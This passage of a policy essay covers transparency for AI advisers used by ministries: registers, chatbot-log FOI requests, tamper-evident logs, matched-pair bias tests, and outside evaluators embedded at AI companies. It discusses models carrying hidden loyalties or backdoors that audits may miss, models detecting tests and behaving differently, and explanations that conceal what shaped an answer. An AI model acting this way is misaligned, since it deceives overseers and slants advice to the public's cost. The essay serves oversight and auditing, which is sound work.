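| The sponsor's name | A sponsor with ties to the developer or a minister | Public pressure on one official |
| The model and version | Several "independent" opinions that come from one model | Some help to attackers |
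| The developer and the contract | A developer with a stake in the decision, or terms that block inspection | Disputes over prices and trade secrets |
| The system prompt and its changes | New instructions that favour someone just before a decision | Easier gaming by people who want a good result |
| The source documents | A library without the critical reports | Copyright and confidential files |
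| The questions asked | Loaded wording, or repeated attempts until an answer suits | Less candour, and a lot of redaction |
| The advice given | A persistent lean towards one party | Exposure of negotiating positions and rejected options |
| Whether the advised body followed it | A minister who ignores warnings or uses the adviser as cover | Political embarrassment |

These items are more useful when published together. A new line in the system prompt may look harmless until a reader sees that somebody added it a week before a tender closed.

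Facts about the system, such as its model and sponsor, rarely change, so a ministry can keep them on one page and update it. Caputo proposes a similar record for American agencies, a "Model and System Dossier" covering each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. New questions and answers arise every day, and publishing them takes far more work. If 1,000 officials each ask 20 questions a day, and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one for secrets and personal data, the checking takes about 667 hours a day, the work of 89 full-time staff. The ministry should therefore log every question but publish only those that informed decisions. At half an hour per entry, 240 recommendations would take 120 hours.

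### How existing registers perform

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template in which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, how it works and how it affects decisions. While the scheme was voluntary, it produced only seven records, according to Public Law Project's *Ministers urged to amend Data Bill and make Government AI transparent*. Public Law Project's own register, which it compiled from investigations by journalists, campaigners and academics, listed 55 tools.

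The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The number of published records had reached 59 by May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every in-scope tool they had identified by March that year, and calls this a "full picture". That is too generous, because the exercise left out arm's-length bodies and any tools that departments had overlooked or adopted after March.

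The larger problem for AI advisers is the standard's scope. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about particular people or organisations. It generally leaves out analytical models that support broad policy-making and civil servants' ad hoc use of products such as Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings. A tool that sorts responses to a consultation is in scope, but an analyst's use of a chatbot to ask whether private companies should maintain the roads probably isn't. Departments may volunteer records for other tools, and there is one for Redbox, the in-house chatbot.

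Enforcement is also mild. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, a minister described the standard as a policy mandate, not a legal requirement, and said that the government enforces it when teams ask for money. But a team that admits it will not comply is not automatically rejected and only has to explain why, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). When a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of AI systems, the minister Ian Murray pointed to the ATRS, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). He did not mention a fuller public list, so Britain probably does not have one.

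American federal agencies have had to list their AI uses since December 2020, and the total of 3,611 given above comes from their 2025 inventory. The Washington Post had earlier counted nearly 3,000 uses at 29 agencies, up more than 75% in a year, according to a summary by the Revolving Door Project. Some of that rise may reflect better reporting, since a newly listed system may be an old one that the agency had previously failed to list.

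*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a 2024 federal memorandum was replaced in April 2025, the new version kept the AI inventories but dropped the requirements that agencies tell affected people about AI use and let them opt out. The team also read 49 governance documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. The document that directs North Carolina's agencies to notify people whom AI may affect also says that it creates no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that a public inventory may win trust before anyone can use it to challenge a decision, though they present this as a risk to test, not something they observed. A register of AI advice could reduce that risk with little extra work by naming, in every entry, an office that accepts complaints and has the power to act on them.

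State inventories are also incomplete. News From The States found that New York's inventory left out the Office of Children and Family Services, although the office had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers. It also left out chatbots used by at least seven county social services departments. A government that lists only what its central agencies run will miss advice that comes through contractors and local offices.

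In Australia, high compliance with a disclosure rule hasn't guaranteed useful information. Federal agencies have had to publish statements on their AI use since February 2025, and ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* counts 112 that have done so, three that haven't and 11 that are exempt. But ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that a University of Sydney-led team found many of the statements hard to locate or uninformative. On the separate subject of automated decisions, OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* found that 17% of the agencies it reviewed disclosed such systems, while another 9% probably used them without saying so. About a third of the apparent users had disclosed nothing, and the information commissioner's office learned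 of them only from outside sources.

### A minister's chatbot records

Registers describe systems, but freedom of information requests can sometimes reach the advice itself. In March 2025 New Scientist published ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had turned down the journalist's initial request. It agreed once he asked only for queries made "in an official capacity", according to London Freelance Branch's *What’s been advising government on ‘AI’ policy?*

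The release contained seven questions. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reported that Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. None of these questions suggests capture, but seven are too few to reveal a slant, and a list of questions and answers can't show whether any of them affected policy. The question about small businesses is the most interesting, because ChatGPT's developer would gain from policies that increased the use of AI, and London Freelance Branch asked whether Kyle should have declared a conflict of interest in consulting ChatGPT.

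People who asked for more got very little, partly because of cost. The UK government cited cost when it refused to release Kyle's full history, and gave the same reason in its *Response* to a request for all ministers' chatbot logs. The cost limit for central government is £600, which the rules convert into 24 hours of staff time. A ministry with a searchable log could answer many such requests in minutes, so it could no longer refuse them on cost grounds.

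Other requests failed because departments said they had no records or refused to release them. In reply to one request, DSIT said that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially. Another request asked for four named ministers' official exchanges with ChatGPT "and other generative AI systems", and DSIT's *Response* (2025) confirmed that the department held the information but withheld it. Both answers could be true if those ministers had used a different product, but an outsider can't tell whether they had. DSIT's *FOI2025-00220* (2025) reported holding no ChatGPT transcripts from ministers' government email accounts, and DSIT's *FOI2025-00257* (2025) refused a request for its employees' chatbot records. The Scottish Government had nothing to release because its ministers said they did not use language models for government business.

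AlgorithmWatch reports that the British government also rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". DSIT gave the same reason for refusing a request for staff emails and Teams messages about the New Scientist article on Kyle's prompts.

Germany has the same difficulty. Besides the digital ministry's denial about Karsten Wildberger, a frequent Claude user, AlgorithmWatch received a similar answer from the research ministry about its minister, Dorothee Bär. When members of the Left party asked in parliament how the federal government was using AI, the government's October 2025 reply mostly pointed them to material it had already published. Chancellor Friedrich Merz volunteered in a speech that he had tried an AI tool, which he did not name, on a pensions bill and found its suggestions astonishing, down to specific wording.

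In all these cases, ministers' offices decide for themselves what counts as official use. A better rule would depend on what the minister asks about. If a minister asks any chatbot, on any account, about a matter the minister may have to decide, the ministry should record the exchange in its log.

### What a published prompt can prove

Some developers publish system prompts without being asked. Anthropic does this for its Claude apps, and xAI promised to do it for Grok after somebody altered Grok's prompt in May 2025. Readers can compare versions to see when a line appeared, and look for instructions that mention a company or a politician.

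Readers can't confirm that the published prompt is the one the system used. Even a genuine prompt may not explain a model's behaviour. Grok consulted Elon Musk's posts, but Willison found nothing in its prompt about doing so. The published prompt may also have little relevance to a ministry's adviser. Anthropic's published prompts cover its own apps, but a contractor that builds an adviser on Claude writes a separate prompt, which only the ministry can release.

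An auditor could inspect the running system on random days and compare its prompt with the published one, but such checks can miss short changes. If somebody ran an altered prompt on five days out of 100, ten random checks would have about a 40% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95¹⁰). It is safer for the software to store the exact prompt with every answer, so that an altered prompt leaves a record even if it ran for only an hour.

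### Reasons to hold back

Officials need to explore bad ideas before they reject them. An analyst who expects newspapers to print every question the next day may ask only safe ones, or may switch to a chatbot on a personal phone, which would leave the ministry with a worse record than before. This is a good reason to delay the release of questions but a weaker reason to withhold the advice, because publishing a model's answers doesn't make its later answers more cautious. London Freelance Branch took the Kyle release as a precedent for treating a chatbot conversation like an email exchange with a person, but officials' questions deserve more protection than the model's answers.

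Security sometimes justifies secrecy too. An attacker who knows which model a ministry uses can practise on a copy, and might plant text online that the adviser will retrieve and follow. But departments can apply this argument too broadly. The National Archives refused to name any of the AI tools it uses, saying that this would probably hinder the prevention or detection of crime. That seems excessive for a list of product names, many of which the suppliers advertise. Under the ATRS policy, which is more careful, departments can describe a sensitive detail in general terms, or mark a single field as exempt and explain why. They withhold the whole record only in rare cases, such as when they can't admit that the tool exists.

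Developers may object that publication exposes trade secrets. The UK government answers that companies selling tools for decisions about the public should accept this level of openness, and tells departments to say so when they invite bids. The timing matters because a ministry has much less bargaining power after it has signed. Prompts that the ministry's own staff wrote are not the developer's secrets. When asked in November 2025 how public bodies would explain decisions that relied on proprietary models, Ian Murray again cited the ATRS, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). A completed ATRS template can describe a proprietary model's role, but it can't show why the model gave a particular answer.

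British research found that members of the public might not look for such records themselves but wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise them, according to Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*. Publishing the records is therefore useful even if most people never read them, as long as such specialists exist. ANU Cybernetics' software checks the Australian statements every day and has recorded 436 changes since November 2025, which ordinary citizens would probably have missed. A losing bidder has an even stronger motive to read the entry on its own bid. Registers therefore need to be searchable by software, and entries need to appear while an objection can still change the result.

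### Who sees what, and when

Tiered access gives different readers different amounts of detail. In the imaginary transport ministry, the national auditor could read the whole log at any time. The parliamentary transport committee would see unredacted entries in confidence. The public would get an entry for each decision, with a reason for anything the ministry had removed. The auditor should be able to order the release of anything the stated reason doesn't cover, so that staff can't use the confidential tier to hide embarrassing material.

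Delayed release protects the discussion without hiding it permanently. The ministry could publish the advice when the minister announces a decision but before anyone signs a contract, so that it can still rerun the tender. It could publish exploratory questions after two years. The risk of delay is that somebody will rewrite the record before its release.

A tamper-evident log addresses that risk. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second text with the same fingerprint. Each new fingerprint in the log also includes the previous one:

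fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

If someone alters entry 50, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Each evening, the ministry sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor and publishes it. If someone later rewrites an old entry, the chain will no longer match the published fingerprints. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the text as long as the software adds random characters to each entry before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, a reader could guess a short question, calculate its fingerprint and see whether it matched.

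A court may need to verify one entry without reading the others. With a simple chain, it would need data about every entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. To check one entry among 20,000, the court would need about 15 other fingerprints and none of the other entries' text.

None of this helps if an entry was false or missing from the start. The software that connects officials to the model should therefore write the log, and neither the sponsor nor the policy director should be able to edit it. The auditor can also compare the log with the supplier's bill. If the supplier charged for 412 requests and the log contains 409, someone needs to explain the other three. Neither measure would detect questions that a minister typed into a personal account.

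### Checking the reasons

A busy reader may mistake an AI adviser's reasons for a record of how it reached its recommendation. A model writes its explanation the same way it writes everything else, by predicting text, and a plausible explanation can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this by giving models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on the new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

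In AlgorithmWatch's tests with German politicians, the model sometimes interpreted the evidence differently depending on the recipient, which shows how this could look in a briefing. In one pair of emails, the two offices also expressed opposite worries about AI regulation, so the recipient's party may not have been the only cause. But each office received an answer presented as based on the evidence, and neither could have found the problem from its own answer alone.

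Sometimes the model's explanation does reveal the influence. AlgorithmWatch asked for ratings of the same argument for nuclear power, changing only its stated source. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when attributed to a university research institute and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which normally opposes nuclear power. The model's explanation was that such a view was implausible coming from the foundation. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously when it comes from a known opponent of its conclusion.

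A sponsor should therefore compare the adviser's stated reasons with the log. If the advice cites the auditor's report, the log should show that the software retrieved it, and the cited passage should support the claim. If the stated reason is that cost mattered most, the system prompt should not contain an instruction to favour experience. These checks can expose a false reason, but they can't prove that a reason consistent with the record was the real one.

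Ministers' reasons need the same check. If a minister claims to have followed the adviser, the adviser should have been consulted before the minister announced the decision.

### A sample register entry

Everything in this entry is invented. It concerns one recommendation to the imaginary transport ministry.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Adviser and purpose | Road Maintenance Adviser, which compares ways of maintaining public roads |
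| Sponsor | Ana Keller, deputy head of roads. Stand-in: Tomas Lind, legal department |
| Model | Model M, version 4.2, in use since 10 January |
| Developer and contract | Company A built the model, and Company B adapted it. €1.8 million over three years |
| System prompt | Version 12, in use since 24 February. It adds "give extra weight to experience". The policy director requested the change, and the sponsor approved it |
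| Last search for slants | 20 February, none found |
| Sources | 14 documents, listed in full. One contains a company's confidential prices, and only the auditor and the committee can read it |
| Question, 3 March | "Which arrangement would cost less in the northern region over ten years, including supervision?" |
| Earlier attempts | Four questions on the same subject since 24 February. The auditor can read them now, and the public in two years |
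| Advice | Keep the public workforce, at €44 million. A private company would cost €41 million, plus €5 million for supervision |
| Summary for the minister | "Private maintenance would cost €41 million, against €44 million for the public workforce." |
| Decision, 12 March | Private maintenance, "because it costs less". Advice not followed |
| Publication and signing | Published 13 March. The ministry will not sign before 24 March |
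| Complaints | To the national auditor, who can suspend the adviser |
| Log fingerprint | 7c1e…a40b |

A reader with no technical knowledge can see that private maintenance would cost €46 million with supervision, €2 million more than the public workforce, and that the summary left out the supervision. The roadworkers' union has eleven days to complain before the ministry signs. The entry does not prove that the policy director misled the minister on purpose, since someone in a hurry might have written the same summary. The auditor would want to read the four earlier questions and ask why the director wanted the new line about experience. The dates also show that the last search for slants was four days before that line was added, so nobody had tested the adviser with the instructions it used for this advice.

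## Testing the advice, and deciding who runs the tests

In the invented register entry, the last search for slants had found none. The entry didn't include the search method or the searchers' employer.

A matched-pair test is the most direct way to search. Testers ask the adviser the same question twice, change only who would benefit, and see whether the advice changes. Economists have long tested employers for discrimination in much the same way, by sending identical job applications under different names.

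### Running a matched-pair test

Suppose Company C maintains the roads in the northern region, and an official once asked the transport ministry's adviser whether to extend its contract by two years. The charter doesn't let the adviser rank named bidders, but ordinary questions like this one still mention companies. A test would go as follows.

1. The national auditor draws past questions at random from the ministry's log, together with the documents the software retrieved for each. The sponsor has no part in the choice.
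2. The testers write a second version of each question, in which Company D takes the place of Company C. They make the same swap in the documents and leave the price, the safety record and everything else alone.
3. They put both versions to the system that officials actually use, with its current model and system prompt. Each version gets its own conversation, so that the first answer can't affect the second.
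4. Somebody replaces both names in the answers with "the company" and shuffles the order. Two raters, working separately, decide which answer in each pair is more favourable to the company, or call it a tie. A third rater settles disagreements.
5. The testers set the ties aside, restore the names, and count how many of the remaining pairs favour C and how many favour D.
6. They repeat the test whenever anyone changes the model, the system prompt or the document library.

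A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some pairs will differ even if the adviser is fair. These chance differences should favor each company about equally often. The testers therefore check whether the differences favor one company much more often than the other, because the total number of differences alone is not evidence of bias.

A lopsided count can also have a legitimate cause. If the model learned in training that one of Company C's bridges collapsed, it may be right to rate C lower. Testers can run more pairs with invented company names. If the imbalance disappears, the model is reacting to something about the real companies, and someone has to find out whether it is a good reason to rate them differently. Results are even harder to interpret when the test swaps a private company for the public workforce, because the two differ in ways that should affect the advice,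 such as the cost of supervision.

A language-model rater would save a lot of money, but it might share the adviser's slant, especially if both run on the same underlying model. People should rate at least a random sample of the advice.

### How many pairs it takes

Only the pairs that differ carry information about a slant. Call the share of them that favour Company C *p*, which is 0.5 for a fair adviser. The testers have to choose how often they are willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% risk of accusing a fair adviser and an 80% chance, known as the test's power, of catching a slant of a given size. The number of differing pairs they need is then roughly:

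n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. For a 55–45 tilt, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.05. Dividing them gives about 28, and 28 squared is about 780. With 780 differing pairs, the testers would raise the alarm if 418 or more favoured the same company.

| Tilt among pairs that differ | Differing pairs needed | Total pairs, if one in five differs |
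|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | About 4,900 | 24,500 |
| 55–45 | About 780 | 3,900 |
| 60–40 | About 195 | 975 |
| 70–30 | About 47 | 235 |

The transport ministry's adviser has made 240 recommendations since March. If the testers swap the company once in each and the advice differs in a fifth of the pairs, they get 48 useful pairs, just enough to detect a 70–30 tilt. Finding no tilt would therefore rule out only crude favouritism. The testers could get more pairs by rewording each question ten times, but variants of one question tend to get similar answers, so they provide much less evidence than ten separate questions.

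Even a 55–45 tilt is worth testing for. If a fifth of pairs differ, it means that 11% of all pairs favour Company C and 9% favour Company D, a net advantage of 2%. That is the size of the slant that tipped eight decisions in the example of 400 road offices. To find it, two raters would each have to spend five minutes on each of 3,900 pairs, or 650 hours in total. No small town could spare that much time to test its own adviser. If all 400 offices use one system, sharing it makes a slant valuable, but it also means that a single central test takes less than two hours of work per office.

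Frequent testing produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a ministry that tests a fair adviser after each of 20 changes has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). After a first alarm, the ministry should test again with fresh questions, since a fair adviser would fail both tests only about once in 400 times. At 80% power, the test also misses one in five real slants of the size it was designed to detect. A register entry that reports "none found" should therefore give the smallest slant that the test had a good chance of detecting.

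### What the test misses

The line "give extra weight to experience" could easily pass a matched-pair test. If both versions of the question give the company the same 20 years of experience, the extra weight helps C and D equally and the count comes out even. To catch it, testers need a second set of pairs that vary the experience and keep the name the same. They then have to compare the effect on the advice with the weight the ministry's published criteria give to experience.

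A matched-pair test can only reveal favouritism between parties that somebody thought of swapping. It wouldn't detect that a document library leaves out a report critical of every contractor, because both versions of each question have the same gap. Swapping one AI company for another also wouldn't expose advice that favours AI companies in general. Like any test of the model alone, a matched-pair test can't detect a loaded question or a selective summary.

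Deliberate concealment is harder to detect. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, points out that auditors who could only question a model have failed to find objectives that someone had hidden in it. A clean matched-pair result is therefore good evidence against ordinary bias and clumsy tampering, but weak evidence against a secret loyalty.

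Models may also detect a test and behave differently, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists among the limitations of outside testing. Using real questions from the log helps, because they look like the adviser's normal work.

### Records, controls and deeper access

For anything that questioning can't find, the IAPS report by Banerjee and Aarne proposes defences that begin before the model gives its first answer.

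One measure is to keep records of training data. The developer would note where each text came from, when it was collected, how staff filtered or changed it, and which other AI system wrote it, if one did. Such records would be very useful for the transport ministry's fine-tuning. If the contractor trained the adviser on past road awards, most of which went to one company, anyone who read the list of examples would see the problem in an afternoon. Records are less useful for the original training of a leading model, which uses trillions of fragments of text. At that scale, even a very accurate filter lets some harmful material through, and Banerjee and Aarne consider the methods for auditing data badly underdeveloped.

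Developers should also limit who can alter a model. Under Banerjee and Aarne's controls, several people would have to approve a change to the training data or the release of a new version. A log would record who approved it, what tests they ran and how they meant the model to behave. The developer would also regularly compare a fingerprint of the running model with that of the approved version, using the same kind of hash function that protects the ministry's log. This would detect a secret swap of the model, but not a slant that was already there when the ministry approved it.

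Banerjee and Aarne's most relevant warning for elite capture is that a developer's own executives can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as business. Requiring two signatures offers little protection if both signatories report to the same chief executive, so a ministry could ask that one come from outside that chain of command. Splitting the data filters among separate teams, so that few people understand the whole system, makes it harder for one insider to defeat them. But Banerjee and Aarne note that it also concentrates power in those few people.

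The third defence is deeper access for auditors. In a black-box evaluation, auditors see only a model's answers. In a white-box evaluation, they also examine its internal numbers and the patterns these produce as it works, and can often find backdoors that questioning misses. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to run both kinds at every stage of training and to give auditors the training data. White-box work is expensive, and it can't prove that a model has no backdoors, because a skilled attacker may design the model to evade it.

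They therefore add a fourth defence, AI control, which means running a model on the assumption that somebody may have compromised it. Its users log everything it does, give it only narrow tasks and keep it away from other systems. The ministry's charter already limits the adviser to one narrow task, comparing ways of maintaining roads.

A ministry can keep its own log and demand records from its contractor. It probably can't persuade a large developer to open its models to testing, so it would have to rely on testers with more bargaining power. It is therefore important to know whom those testers depend on.

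### When the tested company pays the tester

In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a customer. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

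Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

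The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half, 233 plants, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
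- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit, and 29% of them falsely showed a plant complying. The new system cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system also reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations lower than the colleges measured, and the new system narrowed that gap by 50% to 70%.

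Duflo and colleagues also measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the improvement, not that the new system attracted more honest firms.

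The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because repeat measurements do little if a plant can still hire an auditor known to be lenient, and a better-paid auditor who faces no checks can take the money and change nothing. They also caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

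### Copying Gujarat

A government could copy all four parts. The national auditor would keep a list of approved testers, assign them to AI advisers at random, and pay them from a fund that every ministry contributes to. The fee would have to cover the work the test requires. If raters cost €60 an hour, the 650 hours for a 3,900-pair test would cost €39,000 before any other expense, so a tester who offers to do it all for €10,000 is probably planning to skip most of it.

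A second team would then repeat a random fifth of the tests. If a tester falsified three reports out of ten, the second team would have about a 49% chance of checking at least one of them (1 − 0.8³). If the tester falsified all ten, the chance would be 89%. A random draw also stops a developer from rewarding a friendly tester with next year's contract.

A second team can measure a chimney's true level of pollution, but it has to judge whether one of an AI adviser's answers is kinder than another. It should therefore compare its total counts with the first team's and not expect to agree on every pair of answers. Testers also need to save every answer, since the developer may replace the model before the second team arrives.

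A bigger difficulty is that there may be too few qualified testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while a government might find only a handful of organisations able to test AI systems well. Choosing among four firms by lot would not make them very independent if they all hope to work for the same developers.

The factories cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. If ministers ignored the test results, a more honest tester would produce better reports, but the advisers would stay as slanted as before.

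### Testing for loyalty to the government

Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate readings, but a government that benefits from slanted advice may not. The Foundation for American Innovation's argument about who should test AI in the United States starts from this possibility.

By its account, every institution now able to evaluate the leading models sits in the executive branch, under the president. They include the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and the agencies' own testing teams. These bodies have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but no comparable reason to look for one that favours the president or the officials who run them.

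The executive also has unusual power over the developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. The Commerce Department grants or withholds export licences for the chips they need, and other parts of the executive enforce competition law and decide which products are secure enough to buy. These powers give developers more reason to please officials without being told to. The foundation adds that officials who have access to a model for testing can also use that access to influence how it behaves.

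It offers a precedent from social media. During the pandemic, officials in the Biden White House pressed platforms to remove posts they considered misinformation. Two lower courts found that this probably amounted to unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The case shows that an administration will press technology companies, but not that it would have one build a secret loyalty into its AI.

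The foundation wants Congress to create its own evaluator, either inside the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive on Congress's behalf, or as a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government uses, including ordinary commercial ones. It would check that they are loyal to the law over any official, report to Congress and publish what it could. The foundation relies on the IAPS report for the testing methods, but all four policies that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would go through the executive branch. They include standards written by a Commerce Department institute and exercises in which intelligence agencies test developers' security.

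One objection is that the argument rests on incentives, and the foundation doesn't point to any model that is loyal to an administration. Congress also has its own interests, and its evaluator would have little reason to look for a model that favours powerful committee chairs. When the president's party controls both houses, the evaluator might face pressure from the same people as before. The president also nominates the head of the Government Accountability Office. The executive may also refuse to let a congressional body into classified military systems, where a hidden loyalty would do the most damage.

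The foundation also hopes that developers will cooperate, because a company pressured to insert a loyalty into its model could truthfully reply that an evaluator would detect it. That reply would be true only if the evaluator had deep access and much better methods than exist today. The foundation's interim plan, for nonprofits to start auditing commercial models immediately, has the same limitation. Nonprofits could still usefully test models with matched pairs of questions, for instance by asking whether a president may take some disputed step and changing only the president's party.

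These objections weaken the case for replacing the executive's evaluators, but not the case for adding a second one. The executive would still look for loyalty to developers and foreign states, and Congress's evaluator would look for loyalty to the executive, so each would have a motive to find what the other might prefer to overlook. This arrangement would work poorly in countries where the government normally has a majority in parliament. There, it would be better to put the second evaluator in the national auditor's office.

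### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator without legal powers needs the developer's permission to look inside a model. In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers began giving outside evaluators this access. The evaluators are looking for dangers such as models that deceive their developers, and none of the announced projects concerns slanted advice to governments. But the terms of access show how much a developer will voluntarily let evaluators see, and how much control it keeps over what the public learns.

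The case for on-site evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. This also applies to a secret loyalty, because an evaluator present during training can see who changed the data and who approved the change.

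Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require redactions.

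OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the agreements. The most detailed public accounts of the terms are Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

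| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for METR's team | Selected models and records. OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Length | Ongoing, under a pledge by its chief executive | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic chooses | OpenAI chooses, and approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Redactions | Non-public information | Confidential information, but in Apollo's case not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
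| What evaluators may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | The conditions of the work, and how redactions affected the conclusions |
| Further restrictions | Evaluators other than METR have less access and narrower publication rights | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than that, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge. He also quotes a condition that bars Apollo from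 publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If an engineer described an order to favour a politician, Apollo would therefore find it hard to cite that account in public unless the order had also left a written trace.

Anthropic's terms look more generous, but in their first big test, readers still had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR, it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping its competitors,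 which may well be true, and METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although their leaders had publicly endorsed editorial independence. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if assessors find that a ministry's AI adviser favours one contractor, the sponsor needs to know the same day, because every further answer may do harm.

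Critics doubt that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can check it at all. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

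METR's record suggests that it won't only flatter Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a section of the company's risk report and concluded that the evidence in it was inadequate. It also pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. So an evaluator with friends at a company can publish unwelcome findings about it. No case has yet tested whether it would do so if the findings threatened the company's largest contracts.

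Gyges's point about revocable authority is better supported. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. A developer that can refuse a government institute can also end its arrangement with a nonprofit.

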